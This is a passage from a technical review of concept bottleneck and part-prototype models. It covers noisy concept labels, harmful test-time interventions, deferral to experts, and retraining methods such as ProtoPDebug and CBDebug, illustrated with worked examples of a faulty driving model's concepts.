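Park and colleagues reduced the damage with sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing training method that searches for network weights whose loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It raised task accuracy on birds from 50% to 54% with 20% of the labels flipped, but only from 4% to 5% with 40% flipped. The method also raised accuracy from 74% to 79% with no labels flipped, so its benefit may not come specifically from tolerating wrong labels.

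Penaloza and colleagues changed the training loss instead. Their method, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), adapts a technique for training language models on people's preferences between two answers. It only requires a concept label to be better than the value the model would otherwise produce, not to be correct.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the annotator's label. Ordinary training pulls the model towards the label with a strength of 1 − p. CPO first draws a concept value at random from the model's own prediction. If the value matches the label, nothing changes. If it differs, which happens with probability 1 − p, the ordinary pull applies. The average pull is therefore

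(1 − p) · (1 − p) = (1 − p)².

Suppose the model correctly gives "no red light" a probability of 0.8, but the annotator has marked a red light. Then p is 0.2, and CPO reduces the pull towards the wrong label from 0.8 to 0.64. If the label had been correct, p would be 0.8, and CPO would have reduced the pull from 0.2 to 0.04. CPO therefore weakens the influence of correct labels too, and in this example by a larger factor.

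Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels disturb CPO's updates no more than they disturb ordinary ones. However, the proof compares only the size of the disturbance, so halving the ordinary loss would also satisfy the inequality. The formula gives a more specific reason to expect CPO to be less confident when some labels are wrong. If 20% of the labels for a set of similar images are wrong, the updates balance when an ordinary model gives the correct value a probability of 0.8, or when a CPO model gives it about 0.67. Both probabilities round to the correct value. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers covered the part of a bird that a concept referred to, and the CPO model gave the concept a probability of 0.53, while the ordinary model gave it 0.01.

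The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. In one of them, Penaloza and colleagues flipped 10% of the bird labels that annotators had been most confident about, rising to 40% of those they had been least confident about:

| Training | Task accuracy | Concept detection (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, original labels | 75.3% | 93.7% |
| Ordinary loss, some labels flipped | 73.3% | 87.6% |
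| CPO, original labels | 80.0% | 95.2% |
| CPO, some labels flipped | 79.3% | 91.3% |

CPO did better in both conditions, but with both losses the flipped labels harmed the concepts more than the predictions. The extractor and aggregator were trained together, which may have let predictions stay accurate while the concepts got worse. Joint training could also help explain why task accuracy fell much less than in Park and colleagues' experiments, but the two studies differ in other ways. On a set of celebrity faces with no flipped labels, CPO raised task accuracy from 28.3% to 31.0% but lowered concept detection from 87.3% to 85.7%.

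CPO's analysis assumes that the task labels are always correct. It also assumes that the annotator's value is preferable to the model's, which is most plausible early in training. Labels with random errors can meet the second condition on average, but consistent errors, such as calling every brake light a red light, violate it. Labels applied to a whole species have the same problem whenever a bird is photographed from behind. Park and colleagues mostly assumed independent errors, although they also tested flips that occurred only where the species label was wrong. Neither method can correct annotators' consistent mistakes.

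### Concepts with no agreed meaning or no name

Methods for noisy labels assume that each concept has a true value that annotators sometimes get wrong. But two careful readers might disagree about whether an email contains "time pressure" without either being mistaken, because one might count any deadline and the other only a threat of consequences.

Bogani and colleagues tested both vague and concrete concepts. In the email task, participants changed 22% of the concept values that differed from the reference annotation and 9% of those that matched it. In the bird task, where the concepts were visible features, they changed 33% and 5%, respectively. Participants therefore followed the annotation less closely for emails, as one would expect if they understood the concepts differently. But the tasks also differed in other ways, such as how familiar people were with the material.

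Asking annotators for probabilities, as Collins and colleagues did, lets them express doubt, but averaging their answers can hide disagreement. An average of 0.5 may mean that the annotators are split between two firm answers or that all of them are unsure. A split calls for a clearer definition of the concept, while shared doubt may mean that the email itself is ambiguous. A developer needs each annotator's answers to tell these cases apart, and the original bird dataset doesn't record who gave which label.

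Some useful concepts may have no name. Bontempelli and colleagues require concepts to be meaningful, easy to interpret and useful for the task, and they would use further supervision to improve any that people cannot interpret. This makes debugging easier but may remove a valuable concept. For example, a unit in a medical model might respond to a texture that no doctor has described. The texture could be an early sign of disease or a trace left by one hospital's scanner.

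People might still learn to recognise such a concept. A developer could show them images with high, medium and low activations and ask them to predict the unit's response to new images. If they succeed, they can give the concept a new name and discuss it. Showing that the texture is a sign of disease would still require medical evidence, or at least scans from other hospitals.

### A wrong concept or a different definition

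Suppose a driving model's "pedestrian" unit also fires for cyclists. A supervisor who expects it to fire only for people on foot would mark this as an error, but the broader category may suit the stopping rule better, because the car should also stop for a cyclist crossing its path. The unit would be wrong under a traffic rule that treats cyclists and pedestrians differently.

Suppose a "pedestrian" unit also responds to cyclists, and a "red light" unit responds to brake lights. Both units depart consistently from the supervisor's definition, and both can lead to correct decisions in the training data. Neither concept accuracy nor agreement between annotators can show that the first is a reasonable category and the second a coincidence, because both measures take the supervisor's definition as the standard. The difference appears only when circumstances change. On an otherwise empty road,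 a car should still stop for a crossing cyclist, but the brake-light unit will miss a red light because there are no cars ahead.

No established test separates a wrong concept from a legitimate alternative. A developer can write down what each concept is for and try it under several rules that depend on it, but a concept may be acceptable under one rule and harmful under another. Future uses are also hard to list, especially when reuse is the reason for having concepts.

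### Whether people find concept errors behind correct predictions

No study appears to have directly tested whether people find concept errors when the prediction is right. Bogani and colleagues come closest, since they recorded which concepts participants changed and knew which values were wrong, but their reported rates combine items with correct and incorrect predictions. Concepts are probably wrong more often when the prediction is wrong, so many of the errors participants corrected may have come from those items. Bogani and colleagues also did not systematically vary concept accuracy, and they describe their supplementary analyses of it as exploratory.

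Even the combined rates suggest that people are unreliable at identifying wrong concept values. Suppose a model gets 10 out of 100 concept values wrong. At the rates from the bird task, participants would change about three of the wrong values and four or five of the correct ones. At the rates from the email task, they would change about two wrong values and eight correct ones. Participants may have made some of their changes to see how the prediction would respond. Furby and colleagues classified almost half of the dermatologists' changes as this kind of exploration.

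Participants also had little reason to correct a concept when they agreed with the prediction. Bogani and colleagues paid a bonus for classifying the items correctly, not for finding wrong concepts, and about a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. A participant may have noticed that the model had missed a bird's striped chest but left the concept unchanged because the predicted species was right.

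A direct test would ask participants to mark every concept they believe is wrong and reward them for accuracy. Each error would appear with a correct prediction for some participants and an incorrect one for others, so that differences in how hard the errors are to spot could not explain the result. Another group could judge the concepts without seeing any prediction. If that group found more errors than the people who saw a correct prediction, hiding the prediction during inspection would be an easy improvement. Bogani and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could already compare how often participants changed wrong concepts under correct and incorrect predictions. This comparison would not show which errors participants noticed but left unchanged.

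## Correcting concepts when the model is in use

When someone notices a wrong concept value in a running model, they can overwrite it and let the aggregator compute a new prediction. Such interventions are a main argument for concept bottleneck models, because a radiologist can tell the model that an x-ray shows a bone spur without knowing anything about the network. But correcting a concept can also make a correct prediction wrong, especially if the aggregator has learned to predict from faulty concept values.

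### What happens during an intervention

Suppose the extractor has produced the values ĉ_1, …, ĉ_k, and a person has checked a set S of them. The aggregator then receives

c̃_i = the true value c_i if i is in S, and ĉ_i otherwise,

and computes the prediction again from c̃. The extractor does not run again, and no weight changes in either part of the model. If the same image arrives a minute later, the model will make the same mistake, so a permanent repair requires retraining.

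In 2020, Koh and colleagues simulated the expert by looking up true values in the annotations. Their x-ray models graded knee arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and correcting two of the ten clinical concepts lowered the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the bird photographs, they corrected attributes in groups, so that one answer set all the attributes for wing colour. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups.

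The training scheme also affected how much corrections helped. On the x-rays, the independent bottleneck had a slightly higher error than the joint one before any correction (0.435 against 0.418), but a lower error once all ten concepts were correct. The independent model's aggregator had been trained on true concept values, the kind an expert supplies. A joint model that gave concept errors too little weight in training got slightly worse when it received the true values.

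Koh and colleagues described the bird results as optimistic, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and every bird of a species had the same attributes.

### How a true value can spoil a correct prediction

The car from the first section shows how this can happen. Its "red light" unit fires for red lights and pedestrians, and its "pedestrian" unit never fires. Suppose its aggregator is learned and has adapted to these units:

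score = 2 · "red light" + 0 · "pedestrian" − 1,

where the car stops if the score is positive. The "pedestrian" weight could have any value without affecting the training predictions, because the unit is always 0. Here it is 0.

A pedestrian now crosses at a green light. The extractor outputs (1, 0), although the true values are (0, 1), and the car correctly stops. The table shows what happens when a person corrects the values, both for this aggregator and for the fixed rule "stop for a red light or a pedestrian":

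| Correction | Values after correction | Adapted aggregator | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1, stop | stop |
| "Red light" only | (0, 0) | −1, go | go |
| "Pedestrian" only | (1, 1) | 1, stop | stop |
| Both | (0, 1) | −1, go | stop |

The car drives on with the adapted aggregator even after the person has corrected every concept. With the fixed rule, two corrections restore the right action, but if the person corrected "red light" first, the car would drive on until they corrected "pedestrian". Correcting "pedestrian" first avoids this.

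Species-level labels can cause a similar adaptation. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of black terns, most of which have black underparts in the photographs. The usual majority vote labels the underparts black for every bird of the species, so the aggregator learns to associate black terns with black underparts. If someone correctly enters "white" for a black tern with white underparts, the model may predict a different species. For these exceptions, an intervention lowered the error only if it inserted the majority value, which was false for those birds.

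Shin and colleagues also intervened on bird images whose concepts were already all correct. This should have had no effect, but the error rose to more than seven times its original value. The cause was a common practice of entering 0 for any attribute that is not visible, which records a bird with a hidden black wing as not having a black wing.

Leakage adds another risk, because overwriting a score also deletes any extra information it carried. In the earlier coin example, the scores 0.9 and 0.8 both meant "present" but revealed different labels. Replacing both with 1 removes the difference the aggregator used to distinguish those labels. On SkinCon, a collection of skin images, Shin and colleagues found that interventions raised the average error of sequential and joint models, regardless of which concepts were corrected first. The researchers suspect that the concept list was too limited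 and that the models had relied on leaked information.

A model that leaks can still learn to respond to corrections, but it needs training on corrected values. On the bird task with 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that concept embedding models responded well to corrections if training had included random interventions, but hardly at all otherwise. Large hybrid models also failed to respond until training penalised the label error after replacing all concepts with their true values. The same penalty worked on an ordinary network with no concept loss. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 of its internal units with true concept values, and the network learned to use them. These units also came to predict the concepts moderately well, with a ROC-AUC of about 81%.

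### Harm from partial corrections

That penalty covers only the case in which someone has corrected every concept, whereas a busy user will usually correct a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study what happens in between. They define the harm of correcting a set S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the model's average task loss after the correction and R_∅ is its average loss before. A positive value means that true concepts made the predictions worse. Endpoint harm refers to correcting every listed concept, and partial harm to correcting only some of them.

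Their main theorem shows that interventions can do unlimited harm even when a model meets the two conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed for benign leakage. The listed concept must carry its own contribution to the label (localisation), and a separate residual must carry nearly everything else that matters (sufficiency). The proof uses a small example with a listed concept c, a hidden factor u and the label y = c + 3u, where c and u are each 0 or 1. The residual stores whether u differs from the predicted value of c, rather than u itself.

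Suppose c and u are both 1, so the label is 4, but the extractor predicts c = 0. The residual records that u differs from 0, so the aggregator infers u = 1 and predicts 0 + 3 = 3, which is off by one. A person then corrects c to 1. The residual stays the same, but it now means that u differs from 1, so the aggregator infers u = 0 and predicts 1 + 0 = 1, which is off by three. If the extractor gets c wrong in 5% of cases, correcting those cases raises the average squared error from 0.05 to 0.45.

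Replacing the 3 with a larger number can make the harm arbitrarily large, but only because the numeric label has no upper limit. The sufficiency condition also holds only approximately in this example. The residual lacks about 0.29 bits of the one bit it should carry, and this gap closes only as the extractor's errors disappear, which would leave nothing to correct. The theorem is still a valid warning, since real models meet such conditions approximately at best. It also agrees with an earlier argument by Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the newer paper, that no property of the concept representation alone can guarantee useful interventions because the aggregator matters too.

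In the experiments, harm was more common when the concept list omitted more of what determined the label. Verghese and colleagues first used artificial data with between two and fifteen hidden concepts and five listed ones, few enough to test all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 correction orders. When the model had no training for interventions, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state.

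They then trained hybrid models on bird photographs with 80 different lists of 50 concepts and tested 512 random correction orders for each. Without intervention training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the average loss still rose above its starting value at some point. The rise was usually slight, and the largest rise averaged only 0.0054. However, even a small rise in average loss can include serious damage to a few images.

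The proposed remedy penalises harmful steps directly. During training, it picks a random set of corrected concepts, adds one more correction, and compares the losses:

penalty = max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it).

The penalty can change the residual and the aggregator but not the concept values, because otherwise the model might reduce the penalty by making its concepts less accurate. This penalty and the endpoint penalty together lowered the average largest rise to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

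This remedy works only if the model has somewhere else to store the missing information. In the car example, correcting "red light" first gives (0, 0), the same values as a clear road. An aggregator that receives only these two values must make the same decision for both scenes. A hybrid model could distinguish them if its residual also encoded the pedestrian, but its listed concepts would then explain less of the decision.

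### Which concept to correct first

The number of corrections needed also depends on their order. Shin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the next concept on the bird data. Halving the task error took 43 corrections when concepts were chosen at random, but only 12 when they started with the concepts whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5. On the skin images, choosing the concept expected to change the prediction most worked best, although its advantage over random choice was smaller.

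For the same total number of corrections, making more of them on difficult images also worked better than making the same number on each image. Limiting which concepts can affect the prediction is another way to save effort. The models of Kalampalikis and colleagues, which block connections between unrelated concepts and classes, reached their best accuracy after at most six corrections on one version of a clothing task and nine on another.

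Both of Shin and colleagues' methods depend on the model's own probabilities, so they can fail when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the faulty car gives "red light" a probability of 0.98, "pedestrian" 0.01 and "crosswalk" 0.6. Choosing by uncertainty would have the person check the crosswalk first. Choosing by expected change would also undervalue checking for a pedestrian, because it weights the effect of finding one by the model's probability of 0.01. Correcting the concepts with the largest actual errors first worked very well in the experiments, but it requires knowing the true values in advance.

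### Letting one correction update the others

An ordinary intervention changes only the value that the person enters. If someone confirms that a bird has a white wing, the model's estimate for "white belly" stays the same, although the two often occur together. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that takes the partly corrected concept values and updates only those the person has not supplied. Developers can add this network to a finished model, but training it requires concept labels.

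The table shows how many corrections sequential models needed when concepts were chosen by uncertainty. In the bird data, one correction covers a group of attributes.

| Target | Without the added network | With the added network |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, concept loss cut to a tenth | 23 | 11 |
| Birds, 93.9% task accuracy | about 24 | about 16 |
| Animals, concept loss cut to a tenth | more than 60 | about 16 |
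| Animals, 98% task accuracy | 19 | 12 |

The gain was much smaller for celebrity faces, which had only eight noisy concepts. It also shrank when concepts were corrected in a different order than in training.

Other designs build the relations between concepts into the model. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes one that predicts concepts in sequence and uses repeated sampling to work out how correcting one concept affects the others. A faster alternative learns a joint probability distribution over all concepts.

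Any such method reproduces coincidences in its training data. If brake lights nearly always accompanied red lights, confirming a red light on an empty road could switch on "brake lights" as well. The method may also miss the most useful clue, which is how the correction changed a value. In the car example, changing "red light" from 1 to 0 suggests that something else triggered the unit, probably a pedestrian. But the default network of Singhi and colleagues receives only the current values, (0, 0), which look like a clear road. They also tested a version that stores earlier values and could in principle use this clue, but it helped little on the bird data.

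### Experts who also make mistakes

The experiments so far assume that the expert is always right. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop this assumption. In their design, each concept has an additional output that means "ask a person", and so does the final task. The ideal training objective counts one point for each wrong value and adds a fixed cost λ for each question. The best policy is therefore to ask when

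λ + probability that the expert is wrong < probability that the model is wrong.

Suppose the penalty for consulting the expert, λ, is 0.05, and the expert misses 10% of pedestrians in fog. If the model is wrong on 30% of foggy frames, it should defer to the expert, since 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 is less than 0.30. If it is wrong on only 2% of clear frames, it should not defer even to a perfect expert, since λ alone is greater than 0.02.

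Training cannot minimise this objective directly. Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimising their substitute loss also minimises the ideal one, provided that the parts of the model share no parameters and train separately. This condition also keeps the aggregator from adapting to a faulty extractor, because the aggregator learns from true concepts.

In an artificial task, the researchers simulated experts who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. When the penalty for each question was below 0.05, the model left every final decision to the expert. The penalty therefore has to reflect what an expert's time is worth, or the model will stop making decisions. For the bird data, the researchers generated the experts' concept answers at random from the annotators' recorded certainty. Real people may make more consistent mistakes, for instance if they all confuse the same two beak shapes.

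Deferral can catch confident errors that choosing by uncertainty misses, because the model learns from cases in which it was wrong and the expert was right. This training requires the true concept value and the expert's answer for those cases. With enough true values, a developer could often train a better extractor instead, so deferral is most useful for concepts that people recognise easily and the network does not. Deferral also decides about each concept separately, without checking whether the expert's answer will improve the prediction when the other concepts stay uncorrected.

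### Interventions as a test

If inserting the true concepts lowers accuracy, something is wrong with the model or with the inserted values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), the paper in which Parisini and colleagues proposed their leakage scores, turns this into a measure:

S_int = accuracy of a new aggregator trained on true concepts − accuracy of the model's own aggregator when it receives true concepts.

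The comparison with a new aggregator accounts for tasks that this type of aggregator could not solve perfectly even with the right concepts. Suppose the four combinations of lights and pedestrians are equally common. The adapted aggregator in the car gets three of them right when it receives true values, while a new one gets all four, so S_int is 25 percentage points.

S_int is zero for the fixed rule, even though its concepts come from the same faulty extractor. Replacing every concept removes the extractor from the calculation, so the result depends only on the aggregator. The car with the fixed rule has perfect accuracy before and after the intervention, so the intervention reveals none of its concept errors. The same limit applies to independent bottlenecks, whose aggregators have already trained on true concepts.

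Parisini and colleagues conclude that poor performance after interventions always indicates leakage, but that good performance does not rule it out. The first claim has an exception when a concept is inverted and its weight has the opposite sign. Inserting the true value then reverses the concept's effect on the prediction, although the unit carries exactly the information it should. Such inversions are unlikely when training includes concept labels but can easily occur without them.

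A steady rise in accuracy as concepts are corrected is also weak evidence that a model has little leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with every additional group of corrections in models trained to discard extra information, and takes this as a sign of minimal leakage. But the accuracy of Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky hybrid model also rose steadily with corrections.

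*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) adds a check that inserts deliberately wrong concept values. If a model bypasses its concepts, its predictions should change little whether the inserted values are true or false. A developer can run a version of this check without concept labels. Switching "pedestrian" on and off would show that the adapted aggregator ignores it, and anyone who knows what the car is for would recognise that as a fault. The check would not reveal the faulty extractor that feeds the fixed rule, because the rule responds correctly to both values.

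Average accuracy can hide changes in individual predictions, whatever values a developer inserts. If an intervention corrects 5% of the predictions and makes another 5% wrong, accuracy stays the same. Comparing the predictions image by image would reveal these changes.

### Deciding whether to intervene

If a prediction is already right, correcting a concept cannot improve it and may make it wrong. The correction may still be worthwhile for someone who relies on the explanation, or for another system, such as the ambulance, that uses the same concepts. One compromise is to record the true value but leave the prediction unchanged. However, the recorded concepts would then no longer be the ones that produced the prediction, which defeats the purpose of a gray-box model. None of the methods above weighs the value of a truer explanation against the risk of making the label wrong.

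Users also cannot reliably tell in advance whether a partial correction will do harm. Calculating the harm requires the correct label, which is unknown when the model is in use. Developers can measure average harm on labelled test data beforehand, but 50 concepts allow about 10¹⁵ sets of corrections, too many to test them all. A set that is safe on average may still be harmful for a particular image.

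Verghese and colleagues suggest that much of the harm comes from combinations of values that were rare or absent in the aggregator's training data. A model could warn the user about such combinations, but this would not help in the car example, because correcting "red light" first produces the values for a clear road, which are among the most common in the training data.

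## Retraining a model on human corrections

An intervention does not change the model, so a lasting repair requires retraining. Usually a supervisor inspects the model's explanations and marks faulty concepts or weights, and the developer then retrains the model with a penalty for repeating those faults. But retraining also changes the concepts the supervisor judged, so a correction may apply to the wrong concept or push the model towards a new shortcut.

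### Six criteria and three steps

The framework of Bontempelli and colleagues starts from a single decision and its explanation, which lists the concept activations and their weights. The explanation is good if the concepts meet four criteria (C1 to C4) and the weights meet two (W1 and W2):

- C1: The concepts are sufficient to determine the correct label.
- C2: They are approximately independent of each other.
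- C3: Each concept is semantically meaningful.
- C4: Each concept is easy to interpret.
- W1: The weights rank the concepts by their relevance to the task.
- W2: Irrelevant concepts have weights at or near zero.

If an explanation falls short, the supervisor follows three steps:

1. Judge the concepts. Check whether some of them meet the criteria and are together sufficient for a correct prediction.
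2. If so, correct only the weights.
3. If not, correct the concepts themselves.

Judging the concepts first saves work. Suppose a car detects red lights, pedestrians and crosswalks correctly but relies mostly on crosswalks. The lights and pedestrians are sufficient for the right decision, so the supervisor only has to correct the weights. If no unit responds to pedestrians, correcting the weights cannot help.

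The supervisor can correct a concept by labeling its values or by marking which pixels or features it should depend on. Both require knowing what the concept is supposed to be. If a unit responds to seemingly random patches, the supervisor can only mark it as one the model should avoid. The developer then retrains both parts of the model until it is stable, and the supervisor decides whether another round is needed.

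### A wrong concept that meets all six criteria

Suppose the faulty car, whose "red light" unit also fires for pedestrians and whose "pedestrian" unit never fires, has a learned aggregator with weights of 2 and 0. Its explanations then pass every test:

| Criterion | Why the faulty car meets it |
|---|---|
| C1, sufficient | The "red light" unit is on exactly when the car must stop |
| C2, independent | A unit that never fires is independent of every other unit |
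| C3, meaningful | "Something to stop for" is a meaningful category |
| C4, easy to interpret | The category consists of two everyday things |
| W1, ranked by relevance | The unit that carries the information has the larger weight |
| W2, no weight on irrelevant concepts | The silent unit has weight 0 |

None of the criteria requires a concept's meaning to match its name. C3 comes closest, but a concept can be meaningful without matching its name. Correct concepts might even do worse on C2, because pedestrians often cross when cars have a red light, so the two true concepts are correlated. The requirement may be missing because the framework also covers part-prototype networks, whose concepts have no names.

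A supervisor who trusts the concept names could make a useless correction. A weight of 0 for "pedestrian" looks like a clear violation of W1, so the supervisor might ask for a larger one. The weights would then look right, but no prediction would change, because the unit never fires. Bontempelli and colleagues also suggest correcting concepts in order of their absolute weight. That would put the "pedestrian" unit last, although it is the one that made the ambulance dangerous.

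Another criterion could require each unit to be active exactly when the concept it names is present. Checking this would require concept labels for at least some images. Alternatively, the supervisor could apply C1 to a second task, such as the ambulance's emergency rule. The concepts are no longer sufficient for that task, because they take the same values for a lone pedestrian and a lone red light.

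### Why forbidding concept 1 does not work

Suppose the supervisor has found a concept the model should not use. Methods for black-box models penalise a network for relying on inputs that a person has marked as irrelevant. The same penalty on concept weights would be

penalty = Σ_j (1 − m_j) w_j²,

where m_j is 0 if the supervisor has marked concept j as irrelevant and 1 otherwise.

Bontempelli and colleagues point out that concepts change during training, so an instruction such as "do not use concept 1" soon becomes outdated. If unit 1 stops detecting a watermark and starts detecting wheels, penalizing its use will suppress a useful concept. They also point out that the model can learn the forbidden concept again in another unit.

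In their example, half of the positive images contain a green circle and the other half a pink triangle. By coincidence, every positive training image also contains a yellow square. The model has two prototypes for the positive class. It should use them for the circle and the triangle, but the square alone is enough for perfect training accuracy.

Suppose unit 1 has learned the square, and the supervisor forbids it. The model reduces the weight of unit 1 to 0, learns an identical square in unit 2 and gives it a weight of 2. The penalty applies only to unit 1, so it is now 0² = 0.

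The proposed solution is to remember the forbidden concept c itself and penalise every unit that resembles it:

penalty = Σ_j w_j² κ(c, c_j),

where κ is a similarity between 0 and 1. Both units now have a similarity of 1 to the forbidden square, so the penalty is 0² · 1 + 2² · 1 = 4. Moving the concept to another unit no longer helps.

The penalty can apply to one image, a whole class or the entire data set. A supervisor could forbid "snow" for the class "wolf" but allow it for "winter", or forbid scanner artefacts in x-rays for every diagnosis.

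### Measuring whether two concepts are the same

The penalty works only if κ can distinguish a copy of the forbidden concept from a good replacement. Bontempelli and colleagues propose three versions of κ, but each can fail to distinguish different concepts.

One way to measure the similarity between two concepts is to average the product of their activations, which shows how often they are active in the same images. Wheels and licence plates look similar by this measure because both appear on cars and neither appears on plants. Another way is to use the concepts' heat maps to compare where in each image they are active, which separates wheels from licence plates.

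The difference matters in the yellow-square example. The table assumes that activations are 0 or 1, that no negative image contains any of the three shapes, and that κ is scaled so that each concept has a similarity of 1 to itself:

| Model after retraining | Similarity to the forbidden square | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the square, weight 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Circle and triangle, weight 2 each, compared by shared images | 0.71 each | 5.7 |
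| Circle and triangle, weight 2 each, compared by location | 0 each | 0 |

When κ compares shared images, the intended model gets a larger penalty than the faulty one. The circle and triangle never appear without the square in the training data, so the measure wrongly counts them as partial copies. Without the scaling, the two penalties would be equal and would still not favor the intended concepts.

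Comparing locations solves this case but fails to distinguish properties of the same object. If a supervisor forbids yellow and every square in the data is yellow, a unit that detects squares will highlight the same pixels as one that detects yellow. The penalty would then suppress the shape along with the colour. Heat maps may also fail to show what a unit depends on.

For part-prototype networks, a version of the penalty that needs less computation takes the dot product of the prototype vectors directly. Bontempelli and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of this product is not obvious. For example, a forbidden prototype (0.5, 0.5) has a dot product of 0.5 with an exact copy of itself but 0.6 with a different prototype, (1, 0.2). The model could therefore get a larger penalty for a new concept than for the forbidden one.

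### Correcting prototypes with image patches

The framework paper contained no experiments. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues then built and tested ProtoPDebug, a tool that penalises the prototypes instead of their weights (*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, 2022).

In each round, a person sees the training images that activate each prototype most, with the active region highlighted. If the region shows something irrelevant, ProtoPDebug cuts out the box containing 95% of the activation and adds it to a set of forbidden patches. The person can also approve good patches. Retraining then adds a forgetting loss:

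forgetting loss = (1/v) Σ_y max act(p, f).

Here v is the number of classes, and act(p, f) is the activation of prototype p on forbidden patch f. For each class y, the maximum covers all the prototypes and forbidden patches of that class, so the model cannot avoid the penalty by moving an unwanted concept to another prototype of the same class. A remembering loss rewards activation on approved patches, so that the model keeps good concepts while unlearning bad ones.

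The first test used five bird species. The researchers added a coloured square to the training images of three of them, with a different colour for each species, and left the test images unchanged. All methods reached almost perfect F1 scores on the training set, so these scores did not reveal the fault. Given simulated feedback with one example of each square, ProtoPDebug matched a network trained without the squares. A rival method, IAIA-BL, penalises prototypes for activating on pixels marked as irrelevant in individual images. It did not reach that level even with every training image marked.

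A second test used real people and natural backgrounds. The researchers selected the five species for which backgrounds misled the network most, so the gains are probably larger than they would be for typical species. In each round, ten new participants without special training judged whether highlighted patches showed part of a bird or only background. ProtoPDebug forbade a patch if at least eight of them said it was background. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* reports that participants took an average of six seconds per image and agreed with each other 96% of the time. With two prototypes per species and five images per prototype, a round would take each person about five minutes.

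After two rounds of corrections, the average test F1 score had risen from 0.56 to 0.69. Activation precision, which measures how much of a prototype's strongest activation falls on the bird, had risen from 0.68 to 0.90. Two species gained 0.26 in F1, while another gained only 0.01.

These results show that people can quickly steer prototypes away from the background, but participants were not asked whether the remaining prototypes detect the right part of the bird. The researchers also turned off the step that normally ties each prototype to a real training patch, because it pulled prototypes towards the unwanted backgrounds.

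The third test was detecting COVID-19 in chest x-rays, where networks often rely on image annotations or traces of the scanning procedure. Feedback from the researchers' own laboratory raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54. Bontempelli and colleagues forbade only obviously wrong prototypes, such as those outside the body or on the arms, and note that a medical expert could identify which parts of the lungs matter. A prototype inside the lungs could therefore still respond to something unrelated to the disease.

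### Feedback about colours and shapes

Marking image patches is a poor way to train a model to ignore colour. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, show this with handwritten digits, where each number has its own colour in the training set. An ordinary network got 100% of the training digits right but only 23% of the test digits, where the colours no longer matched. Its heat map for a misread zero highlighted the zero itself, which looks like the right evidence, but the map could not show that the network was using the colour of those pixels rather than their shape.

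In one approach, a model first turns an image into a table of objects, with columns for properties such as shape, size, material and colour. A second network predicts the class from this table, and an attribution method estimates which entries that network relied on. A human supervisor can respond with a rule such as "never focus on colour", which applies to one image, a class or the entire data set. Retraining then penalises the model for relying on the forbidden entries. The supervisor can also mark irrelevant image regions, and the loss combines both kinds of feedback.

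Stammer and colleagues created CLEVR-Hans, a data set of computer-generated scenes with misleading coincidences. For example, a class might require a large cube and a large cylinder, but in the training images the large cube is always grey. They report that explanations in terms of object properties revealed coincidences that heat maps alone could not, and that feedback on those properties made the model stop relying on the coincidences. The coincidences in an artificial data set are known in advance, but a supervisor of a real system would have to discover them.

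The rules also depend on correct columns. If the "colour" column responded to material, the rule "never focus on colour" would suppress the wrong property. Bontempelli and colleagues similarly criticise the method for assuming a fixed set of concepts and not correcting the concepts themselves.

### Removing concepts and reweighting the data

The simplest correction is to disable an unwanted concept. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) reports that people can use this method to correct a part-prototype network that classifies images of fractures and skin cancer. But the remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and the model may never have learned good concepts to use instead.

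Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, propose a method called CBDebug for what comes after removal. It uses the removed concepts to find the training images that misled the model:

1. Record how strongly each removed concept responds to every training image.
2. Give more weight to images that break the link between those concepts and the label.
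3. Add pictures of the removed concepts to some of the other images, without changing their labels.

In the second step, CBDebug copies the data and shuffles the labels in the copy so that they no longer depend on the removed concepts. It then trains a classifier to tell the original data from the copy. If the classifier gives an image a probability η of coming from the copy, the image gets the weight η/(1 − η). An image whose combination of label and removed concepts is rare in the original but common in the copy might have an η of 0.9 and therefore a weight of 9.

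One of the test sets, Waterbirds, asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The table compares the average weights that CBDebug assigned after one user's feedback with those that would make bird type and background independent, calculated here from the group sizes:

| Bird and background | Training images | Weight for independence | Average weight from CBDebug |
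|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights weaken the link between bird type and background but don't remove it. Before reweighting, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds were on water. With the average weights, the shares are about 61% and 12%. They would be equal if the link were gone. The added pictures are meant to weaken it further.

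Six computer science graduate students supplied the feedback. Each marked unwanted concepts in four combinations of model and data set, where the second data set, MetaShift, shows cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. PIP-Net learns visual prototypes, while the post-hoc model uses text concepts. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and background the model handles worst:

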